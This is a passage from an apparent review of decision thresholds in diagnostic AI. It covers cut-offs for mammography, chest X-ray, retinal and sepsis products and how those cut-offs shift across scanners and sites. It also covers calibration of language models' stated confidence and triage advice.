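Net benefit is also calculated rather than observed in patients. The calculation counts the full benefit of every true positive, as though clinicians always followed the result and treatment always worked as expected. The South Australian trial of an AI tool for suspected heart conditions shows that these assumptions can fail, because doctors changed their decisions but patients did no better. Vickers and colleagues accept that studies of the effect on patients are sometimes necessary. A decision curve can still make such a study unnecessary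 when it shows that a model would be no better than a default even if everyone followed it.

The defaults may also be too easy to beat, because most surgeons use their own judgement rather than operating extensively on everyone or no one. Researchers can calculate the net benefit of that judgement from the surgeons' true and false positives. Suppose surgeons in transIOTA, without ADNEX, had chosen advanced surgery for 410 of the women with cancer and 90 of those without. At a threshold of 10%, their net benefit would be 0.447. ADNEX, with a net benefit of 0.443, would beat both defaults but do slightly worse than the surgeons.

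## Operating points in diagnostic AI products and what happens at a new site

A surgeon who uses ADNEX sees a probability and can apply a threshold to it. Most commercial diagnostic AI products compute a score, often from 1 to 10 or from 0 to 100, and someone has already decided which scores count as positive. Many of these scores are not calibrated probabilities, so the formula for the decision threshold does not apply to them directly. Developers and hospitals instead choose a cut-off based on the sensitivity, specificity or number of alerts it gave in past patients.

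### Breast screening: one score, several uses

In most screening programmes outside the United States, two readers judge each mammogram, and a panel settles disagreements. AI software scores the same images for suspicion of cancer. Programmes have tried the score in three roles, and a high score has different consequences in each:

| Role of the software | After a high score | After a low score |
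|---|---|---|
| Triage | Two radiologists read the mammogram | One radiologist reads it |
| Replacing the second reader | The software votes for recall | The software votes against recall |
| Safety net | A radiologist who saw nothing looks again | Nothing changes |

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes the triage rule tested in the Swedish MASAI trial, which sent mammograms with a score of 1 to 9 to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 to two. The radiologists also saw marks on suspicious areas, according to Lund University. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and reduced reading work by 44%. That reduction implies that about 12% of mammograms had two readers.

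Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Among 105,934 women, the rate of interval cancers, which appear between two screening rounds, was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with standard reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates. The figures for the AI group describe radiologists working with the software, because no recall decision depended on the score alone.

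Google's mammography software is meant to replace the second reader. It shows a decision for each breast and outlines the suspicious areas. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested it on past mammograms of 115,973 women from five services of the British National Health Service (NHS). They chose a separate cut-off for each service, aiming for the highest sensitivity that its workload and clinical practice allowed. The software had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. In a simulation where it replaced the second reader, human reading time fell by 32% and the programme found about 18% more cancers, but reading for the panel rose by 60%.

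A sensitivity of 54% looks poor only because Kelly and colleagues followed the women for 39 months and counted every cancer diagnosed in that time. When they counted only cancers that the original screening had found, the same software and cut-offs gave a sensitivity of 91.3%. The length of follow-up matters as much for human readers. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) gives the sensitivity of double reading in Swedish data as 93% with one year of follow-up and 54% with three.

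*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) presents a simulation of a design with two cut-offs. The software labels mammograms that score below the lower cut-off as normal and triggers a safety-net alert for those above the higher one. Radiologists decide on the rest without its help. PRAIM, a study at 12 German screening sites, used software of this type. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists in PRAIM found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, at nearly the same recall rate (3.7% and 3.8%). The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the analysis did not capture.

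The software had more influence in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study. A score above a preset limit sent the mammogram to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

The figures of Kelly and colleagues show why a cut-off for one role does not suit another. Among 10,000 women, the Google software flags about 650, of whom 93 have a cancer that doctors diagnose within 39 months. As a reader, it raises six false alarms per cancer. If it were a safety net behind two human readers, the readers would already have found 69 of those cancers. It would raise between 10 and 23 false alarms for each of the remaining 24, depending on how many of the healthy women the readers had also recalled. A safety net needs a higher cut-off than this, or radiologists will soon dismiss its alerts.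 Triage can use a lower one, since a false alarm leads to only one extra reading.

### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Radiologists could save time if software screened out normal X-rays. The dangerous error in this use is clearing an abnormal X-ray, and a cut-off chosen for pointing out findings may not prevent this error often enough.

Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, a European-approved product, gives a score from 0 to 100 for each of ten abnormalities. Its maker did not design it to recognise normal X-rays, so *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* defined "normality" as 100 minus the highest of the ten scores. The paper compared the maker's default cut-off with a conservative one, at which the software left 95% of the abnormal X-rays for the radiologist.

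*Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* tested another model at two cut-offs on 1,910 X-rays, of which 554 were abnormal. The high-sensitivity cut-off gave a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 79%, and the balanced one gave 93% and 87%. On these X-rays, the balanced cut-off would miss about 22 more abnormalities but raise about 108 fewer false alarms. It is better only if a department considers a missed abnormality less than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

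A department cannot judge from sensitivity alone what share of cleared X-rays will be abnormal. In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, the software flagged 62 of 64 abnormal X-rays and cleared 346 of 458 normal ones. Of the 348 it cleared, two were abnormal, or 0.6%. The same article cites a Danish study of similar software with a higher sensitivity, 99.1%, but a specificity of only 28.0%. The Danish patients were sicker, and only 28% of their X-rays were normal. Per 1,000 X-rays, that software would clear about 78 normal ones and 6 or 7 abnormal ones, so roughly 8% of those it cleared would be abnormal.

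Hospitals often cannot change an AI product's cut-off. hChestXR, made by a Turkish company, reports a finding as positive when its score is above 50. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) evaluated it on 920 patients in routine care. The hospital had no access to scores of 50 or less, so the researchers could not draw a ROC curve, check calibration or try another cut-off. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (2025) shows how cut-offs can be chosen when the scores are available. For each type of finding, it plots sensitivity against the share of X-rays that would trigger an alert, and uses the slope of that curve to set separate cut-offs for inpatients and outpatients.

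### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, and screening can find the damage while treatment can still save sight. In 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. A clinic photographs the retina, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and needs a specialist. No doctor reviews the images at that visit. The manufacturer fixed the cut-off and accepts contractual liability for the result, which gives it a good reason not to let clinics change the cut-off. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in the pivotal trial of 900 patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* reports that a competitor, EyeArt, had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88% in its own trial.

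An operating point also depends on what counts as disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* summarises a Dutch validation of IDx-DR in which specialists graded the same images by two sets of criteria. The software's outputs did not change, but its sensitivity for disease that needs referral was 91% under the European criteria and 68% under the international ones.

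Results from ordinary clinics are broadly in line with the trials. *From validation to public health impact* (2026) cites a pooled analysis of 34 real-world studies in which sensitivity was 94% and specificity was 89%. Those figures cover only images the software could grade, and they varied with the type of camera.

There is still little evidence on how newer products perform in patients who need referral, especially those with severe disease. DAIRET, which works inside the electronic patient record, outputs "suspected" or "not suspected". *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026) reports a test of DAIRET on 1,051 patients. DAIRET flagged 271 of them, including all 25 who needed referral, which gives a sensitivity of 100%. With so few cases, however, the confidence interval extends down to 86.3%, and 15 of the unflagged patients lacked a complete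 check. None of the patients had severe disease.

Some makers supply a score to which clinics can apply their own cut-off. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) compared IDx-DR, which returns only a class, with RetCAD, which returns a score that let them fit the cut-off to local patients.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a large supplier of electronic patient record systems, released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and clinicians receive an alert when the score passes the hospital's cut-off.

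Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. At a standard alert cut-off, the sensitivity was 33% and the positive predictive value 12%, figures also cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024). These rates imply alerts in roughly 7,400 stays, about 6,500 of them without sepsis, and no alert for some 1,800 patients with sepsis. Part of the gap with Epic's own figures arose because Epic had defined sepsis using billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

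Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital system can fit to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had fitted the model locally. To compare them, the researchers looked up the cut-off that gave each a sensitivity of 60%:

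| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The second version was better than the first at every site. But a score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan and nowhere else, even after local fitting. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model detects sepsis more easily in people who arrive with it than in complex patients who develop it on the ward.

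The 60% is also somewhat high. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and the study left out patients whose sepsis began in that window. Those patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, so the alerts would catch about 42% of the total. The alerts were also live during the study and may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to define sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate.

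Alert burden is easier to judge in patients per day. From the published counts, the cut-off of 14 in Michigan would flag about 52 patients a day, fewer than 7 of whom would develop sepsis. At MetroHealth, a cut-off of 35 would flag about 14 a day, including 3 with sepsis. The software recalculates the score so often that one patient can trigger many alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found a positive predictive value of 14.5% per hospital stay at a cut-off of 25, but only about 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for a set period, such as eight hours. In the study at four health systems, silencing greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

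### A fixed cut-off on a new scanner

Suppose mammography software flags scores above 30, and 5% of healthy women score above 30 and 12% above 20. The hospital then buys a scanner whose images add 10 points to every score. Women who would have scored between 20 and 30 are now above the cut-off, so the software flags 12% of healthy women instead of 5%. It also detects some additional cancers. The AUROC stays the same, so a validation study that reports only the AUROC would not reveal the problem. Raising the cut-off to 40 would restore the old operating point.

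Researchers ran Mia, a commercial AI system for reading mammograms, on 55,916 mammograms taken in Grampian, north-east Scotland, from 2016 to 2019. Its maker had set a cut-off of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, but had never evaluated the software on the scanner model used there. Although Mia's AUROC was 0.95, at that cut-off it would have recalled 48% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5%.

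The maker then used local data to set a new cut-off of 0.29. At that cut-off, Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% at first, but rose to between 24% and 39% on each scanner after an upgrade of the scanner's software. Mia had not changed, and the human first readers recalled about as many women as before. The maker eventually set two cut-offs, 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it. Together they gave a recall rate of 13%, a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 88%, compared with 5%, 86% and 95% for the first reader.

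That study came out in 2023, and newer products still have the problem. Kelly and colleagues ran the Google software alongside normal screening at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, without letting it affect care. They had set the cut-offs on mammograms from about eight years earlier. In the first two weeks, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. It still ranked the mammograms as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 per breast. Newer scanners explained part of the shift. In the older data, the recall rate had been 6.3% on one scanner model and 10.9% on its successor. Unlike in the Grampian study, the researchers expected a shift and had planned to review the cut-off after two weeks.

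Schurz and colleagues measured how large such errors can be with three AI systems in Sweden. When they set the cut-off on images from GE scanners and applied it to images from Philips scanners, false positives rose by 63% to 442%, and the systems found 11% to 33% more cancers. The reverse mistake is more dangerous because nobody complains about too few recalls. When they applied a cut-off set on Philips images to GE images, the systems lost 13% to 33% of the cancers.

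The mix of patients can also shift an operating point. When Schurz and colleagues set a cut-off on women in their forties and applied it to the whole screening population, which ran up to age 74, false positives more than doubled. A cut-off set on women over 70 reduced the number of cancers detected by 2% to 9%.

Changing the cut-off can't always restore a product's performance at a new site, because it doesn't change how well the score separates diseased from healthy cases. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested a product with a score from 0 to 100 on three scanner models in a Swiss programme. The median score of the cancers found at screening was 75 on Siemens and 74 on GE scanners, but 28 on Philips. With the same cut-off of 23 for all three scanners, the software missed 12 of the 33 screen-detected cancers on the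 Philips scanner. A separate cut-off of 16 raised sensitivity on that scanner from 66% to 77%, still far below the radiologists' 94%, because the software separated cancers from healthy breasts less well on the Philips images.

### Setting a cut-off locally

Setting a local cut-off requires data from patients who have the disease, and they are scarce. For the first local cut-off in Grampian, the maker received 16,204 mammograms with 200 confirmed cancers, and it later needed 35 more cancers from after the upgrade. However, a hospital can run the software on a sample of patients instead of everyone. Schurz and colleagues took all 867 examinations with cancer from one year and five healthy ones for each, 5,201 in total. After weighting the healthy women to restore the true prevalence, they got nearly the same results as from all 40,889 examinations.

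When a service has data on only a few cancers, its estimate of the sensitivity at the chosen cut-off is very imprecise. If it picks the cut-off that catches 18 of its 20 cancers, the estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. With 180 out of 200, the interval runs from 85% to 94%. In both cases the real sensitivity will probably be a little lower than 90%, because the service chose the cut-off to fit the same patients. Blum and colleagues had only 21 cancers for the GE scanner and too few overall to check their cut-offs on separate patients.

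They also used the Youden index. At a prevalence of 0.6%, it gives one missed cancer the same weight as about 170 false alarms. This helps explain why their device-specific cut-offs still flagged 12.7% of the women, twice the share that normally went to a consensus meeting.

The share of people flagged is much quicker to measure than sensitivity. After two weeks, Kelly and colleagues knew the recall rate at each service to within two percentage points, but the whole London study included only 73 cancers. They therefore used recall rates to reset the cut-offs. They wanted the software to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader and to cause less than 2.5 times the usual number of panel reviews. At one service, the software then met the recall target, recalling 6.7% of women compared with the first reader's 4.7%. At the other, it still recalled 10% compared with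 4.7%, so one adjustment was not enough there.

Resetting the cut-off by recall rate is appropriate only if the scores have shifted while the women's risk has stayed the same. If a service starts to screen women at higher risk, more of them should be above the cut-off, and raising it to bring the recall rate back down would miss cancers. Comparing the software's recall rate with that of the human readers provides a partial check. In Grampian, the readers' rate held steady while the software's tripled, which suggested that the images were the cause.

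### Monitoring and control of the setting

A hospital that tracks the share of patients flagged, separately for each scanner and software version, can catch a jump like Grampian's within about a month. Smaller changes are harder to see because the recall rate fluctuates. In London it varied considerably from week to week, for the human readers as well. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable check of sensitivity in any one group of women takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At the pace of the London study, two services together would need four to six months to check sensitivity once across all their women, and years to check it in a small ethnic group. Interval cancers take up to three years to appear.

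Updates to the AI are another reason to check the operating point. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, scores shifted in new versions of one mammography product, so an old cut-off no longer selected the same women.

Who may change the cut-off differs by product. The maker controls it for IDx-DR and hChestXR, hospitals choose the alert cut-off for Epic's model, and in Grampian the maker calculated new cut-offs from the hospital's data. Many screening centres have too few cancers and too little statistical expertise to use full local control well. If the cut-off is locked, the trial results apply to it, but only as long as the local scanners and patients resemble those in the trial. It would be sensible for the screening service to decide how many false alarms it accepts per cancer, and for the maker or a national body to work out which score achieves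 that on each scanner. Both need a record of every change, because they can't interpret a year of recall rates without knowing when the cut-off changed. Regulators have begun to let makers agree such changes in advance.

### A new cut-off or new probabilities

A hospital whose scores have shifted can move the cut-off or recalibrate the scores. If the software shows only yes or no, the two methods can flag the same patients, as long as recalibration keeps the patients in the same order.

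The choice between setting separate cut-offs and converting scores into probabilities matters once someone sees the score. In the Swiss programme, a score of 28 was typical of a cancer on a Philips scanner but fell below the device's cut-off of 37 on a Siemens scanner. Radiologists there read images from several scanners, so with separate cut-offs and unchanged scores they would have to remember which scale applied. Blum and colleagues warn that a low score could lead them to dismiss a suspicious finding. If the software converted both scores into probabilities, the same number would mean the same risk on every scanner. Kelly and colleagues likewise suggest that a calibration step might make cut-offs easier to standardise across sites.

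However, recalibration requires data on patients' diagnoses, while a service can reset a cut-off from the recall rate within two weeks. It makes sense to reset the cut-off first and recalibrate once enough diagnoses are in.

With probabilities, hospitals would also try to keep the probability at which they act constant, instead of the sensitivity. The four health systems in the sepsis study had the same sensitivity at their different cut-offs, but nurses and doctors in Michigan would respond to nearly seven false alarms for each patient with sepsis, and those in Oregon to fewer than three. If both groups consider a missed case equally serious and an unnecessary check equally burdensome, they should act at the same probability of sepsis and accept that the model will catch a smaller share of cases in Michigan.

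## Stated confidence of language models used for diagnosis

Doctors and patients also describe cases to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and get a diagnosis in prose. A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one.

Those probabilities apply to wordings. If a model answers that our patient's tumour is "most likely benign", it could also have written "probably a harmless cyst" or "cancer is unlikely", and each sentence has its own tiny probability. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* contrasts this with conventional classifiers, which give an explicit probability for each class. A language model's text can sound certain even when the underlying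 probabilities are widely spread. Researchers have compared ADNEX's probabilities with pathology results, but a chatbot's "most likely" is not backed by such a comparison.

### Four ways to obtain a probability

The simplest way to get a language model's confidence in an answer is to ask for it. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, had each model answer a question and explain its choice. They then sent the question and answer back and asked for a score from 0 (definitely uncertain) to 100 (definitely certain). This method requires one short extra request and works with any product. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant that asks for the three best guesses with a percentage for each.

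Researchers can also read the token probabilities directly, by asking the model to answer with a single letter or number and looking up the probability of that token. For a list of named diagnoses, *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each name and converts the sums to probabilities that total 100%. Sums of −1 for a benign cyst, −2 for a borderline tumour and −3 for ovarian cancer would give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

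Reading token probabilities takes almost no extra computation, but the supplier has to release them. They were not available for Claude and Gemini in 2024, when Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues chose the models for *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025). The method also works only for closed questions, as *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) explains, because a free-text answer can take many forms. If a model writes out its reasoning first, the probabilities also depend on that text. After writing three paragraphs in favour of a benign cyst, the model will probably give "benign" a probability close to 100%, whatever the scan showed.

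Repeated sampling suits open questions better. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) draws many answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and uses the frequency of each group as the confidence. If 14 of 20 answers mean appendicitis, the confidence is 70%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 88%. Generating twenty answers takes twenty times as much computation as generating one, and a person or a program has to group them. Agreement measures only consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 100%.

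The fourth way is to train a separate estimator on cases with known diagnoses. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) did this in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, using the internal activations of four models that had read descriptions of 768 women, some of whom developed diabetes. The AUROC was about 0.83, as high as that of conventional classifiers. The method needs labelled cases and access to the model's internals. *MoBayes* (2026) uses a language model only for the conversation and a separate Bayesian engine for the probabilities.

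A model's confidence in its answer is different from the probability that a physician compares with a decision threshold. Suppose a model is 60% confident that a patient's chest pain comes from a strained muscle. The other 40% could be nearly all heart attack or nearly all indigestion. A physician who admits patients at a 2% risk of a heart attack needs the probability of a heart attack, so the request to the model has to name that condition.

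### Results on examination questions

Bentegeac and colleagues gave 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination to nine models available in 2024. Typical stated confidence ranged from 90 to 100, mostly in multiples of five, and was nearly as high for wrong answers as for right ones. The AUROC, here the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.52 for GPT-3.5 and 0.70 for GPT-4o. It rose to 0.70 and 0.87 when token probabilities were used instead of stated confidence.

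Boie and colleagues tested models from the next generation, with GPT-4o for comparison, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 specialties. They calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) of the stated confidence in each specialty and averaged it:

| Model | Correct answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
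| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

With only 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model that stated 90% every time would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.024 by chance.

GPT-5 had half the calibration error of GPT-4o, but this may be mainly because it answered more questions correctly. If all the calibration error came from overconfidence, average stated confidence would be about 98% for GPT-4o and about 97% for GPT-5. A model that always states near-certainty becomes better calibrated just by being right more often. GPT-5-nano is better evidence of progress in calibration, because it answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-4o and still had a smaller calibration error. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but second to last in calibration.

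Calibration depended as much on the subject as on the model. Averaged over the six models, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.041 for skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident.

### Training on preferences and for reasoning

After training a language model on large amounts of text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. Raters compare answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kind they prefer. According to *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025), this preference training frequently worsens the calibration of token probabilities, because the reward depends on what people like rather than on how often the model is right.

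Training for reasoning can have a similar effect. Developers give the model problems with checkable solutions and reward it for correct answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) points out that such a reward does not penalise guessing. A model with a 30% chance of being right loses nothing by answering, or by sounding certain. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that models trained this way become excessively confident in wrong answers.

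The remedy is to reward calibration too, for example by subtracting the Brier score of the stated confidence from the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* found that a calibration reward improved calibration substantially while accuracy stayed high. Ma and colleagues got good results in mathematics and programming by keeping accuracy and calibration as separate training goals. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports that models answering questions about medical images can learn to state meaningful confidence from a calibration loss based on the Brier score.

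A low calibration error does not show that a model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model could reach an expected calibration error of zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

### From examination questions to patients

Multiple-choice exam questions include the right answer in a short list of options, but no such list is available when diagnosing a patient. *ROUNDS* (2026) tested seven models on the same cases with and without answer options. Average accuracy was 77% with options and 57% without. On one public set of skin cases, it fell from 80% to 44% when the options were removed. On a private set, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 100% to 85%.

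A model's calibration on examinations can be a poor guide to its calibration on open questions. A model that stated 77% confidence on average in both settings would look calibrated on the examination but be overconfident by 20 percentage points on open questions.

Prevalence also differs between settings. Findings that justify a stated 90% where half the patients have the disease justify only 32% in a clinic where 5% have it. Models can also state probabilities that are too low. *MoBayes* reports that a stand-alone language model was much less accurate for rare diseases, and attributes this to how seldom those diseases appear in the training text.

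There is less evidence on open-ended cases, and it is less favourable. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* cites a study of open-ended clinical scenarios in which agreement between repeated samples separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79, while stated confidence was consistently too high. In the paper's own test on breast tissue, models whose accuracy had fallen to chance, about 50%, still stated a mean confidence of 68% and were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) had models distribute 100% over four possible diagnoses. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, but several models gave substantial probability to clinically unacceptable diagnoses.

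### Triage advice as a hard decision

Triage advice tells a patient how soon to seek care. It is a discrete decision with an operating point, even if nobody chose one. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means advising more urgent care than they need.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for consumers in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it with 60 written cases, each in 16 variants. The product had to choose among staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, and going to the emergency department. It under-triaged the patient in 52% of its responses to clear emergencies and over-triaged the patient in 65% of its responses to clear non-urgent cases.

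The widely known 52% figure rests on only four cases, covering an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. There was no under-triage in a further test with four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the original 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the format:

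| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers within the accepted range, all cases | Under-triage in the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | One letter | 84% | 21% |

In the rewritten emergencies, every free-text answer that counted as under-triage recommended care within 24–48 hours, often the same day. Many of these answers were conditional, such as advice to check blood sugar and go to the emergency department if it was high. In Pauker and Kassirer's terms, conditional advice like this is for a patient between the two thresholds, who should have a test before anyone decides. A four-letter scale has no option for it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that their experiment cannot fully separate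 a change in the advice from a change in its scoring. Even so, a triage error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the answer format used.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage in 5% of answers to respiratory questions for ChatGPT-5.5, 9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13% for Grok 4.1. In high-risk cases the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. Over-triage was between 5% and 7%. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage of 2–17% and over-triage of 8–29% for AI triage tools of all kinds.

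Overall accuracy can hide such errors. Six models reached 89% accuracy in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, but half of the 50 cases needed immediate emergency care, and the models recognised these well. They more often confused cases that needed a routine appointment with cases that could be observed at home. Most patients who consult a chatbot probably belong in those two groups, so accuracy in ordinary use could be lower.

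### An operating point that moves with the wording

A language model's operating point can shift with the way a patient writes, just as a mammography product's shifts with the scanner. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, with ten physicians on three yes-or-no decisions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did.

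GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority judgement in 92% of the original cases, about as often as individual physicians did. When the researchers made the patient's description more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by ten percentage points. Some rewrites may have changed the medical content, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. Averaged over all types of rewrite, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5's fell by 13, while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8.

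Other cues have similar effects. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 13% of responses when the patient's family or friends played down the symptoms, compared with 3% otherwise. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* used real conversations from an emergency department and found that words such as "bleeding" often led to over-triage of minor conditions.

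Language models can still be unreliable when asked to state risk as a number. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) found that adding irrelevant details about the patient made risk scores for hospital admission less stable. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave models the same intensive-care data with different earlier risk estimates. Raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26 percentage points. Some influence is justified if the earlier estimate reflects information missing from the current data. But the models also reacted more strongly to worsening breathing than to an equal improvement, and changing the prompt did not make them update reliably.

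### Setting the operating point by instruction

A clinic might try to choose the operating point by telling the model how bad each error is. Liu and colleagues tested this on the 768 women in their diabetes data. They asked four open models from 2024, two versions each of Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, to answer "high" or "low" risk. Without instructions about how bad each error was, the models had a sensitivity between 88% and 98% and a specificity between 28% and 49%, so each model's default operating point favoured "high".

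The researchers then added a sentence stating how many times worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse. They used 11 ratios, from 20:1 to 1:20, and three phrasings. A model should lean more towards "high" as the stated harm of a missed case increases, and more towards "low" as the stated harm of a false alarm increases. Only two of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing met both conditions. These were the two larger models with the original phrasing, and both models failed with the paraphrases. With one paraphrase, the larger Qwen model moved towards "low" as the stated harm of a missed case increased.

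These models are old and answered without reasoning first, so newer ones may follow such instructions better. Fraile Navarro and colleagues got their highest accuracy, 90% with GPT-5.3 Instant, from a clinician-style instruction to separate how serious a condition is from how urgent it is. That was a single run, and higher accuracy does not show that a clinic can set the ratio of missed cases to false alarms.

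In Liu and colleagues' study, the activations contained good information about risk, but the answers did not follow the stated costs. It is therefore safer to get a probability from the model and apply the threshold in ordinary software.

Applying a threshold to a model's stated probability works only if that probability contains the information the model uses to decide. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout for the probability of a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision. Using the decision as well as the probability to predict the true diagnosis reduced the squared error by about 5–6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama-4 Scout. A threshold on the stated probability would therefore lose some information, but not much with the stronger models.

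### Attaching a threshold and a decision curve

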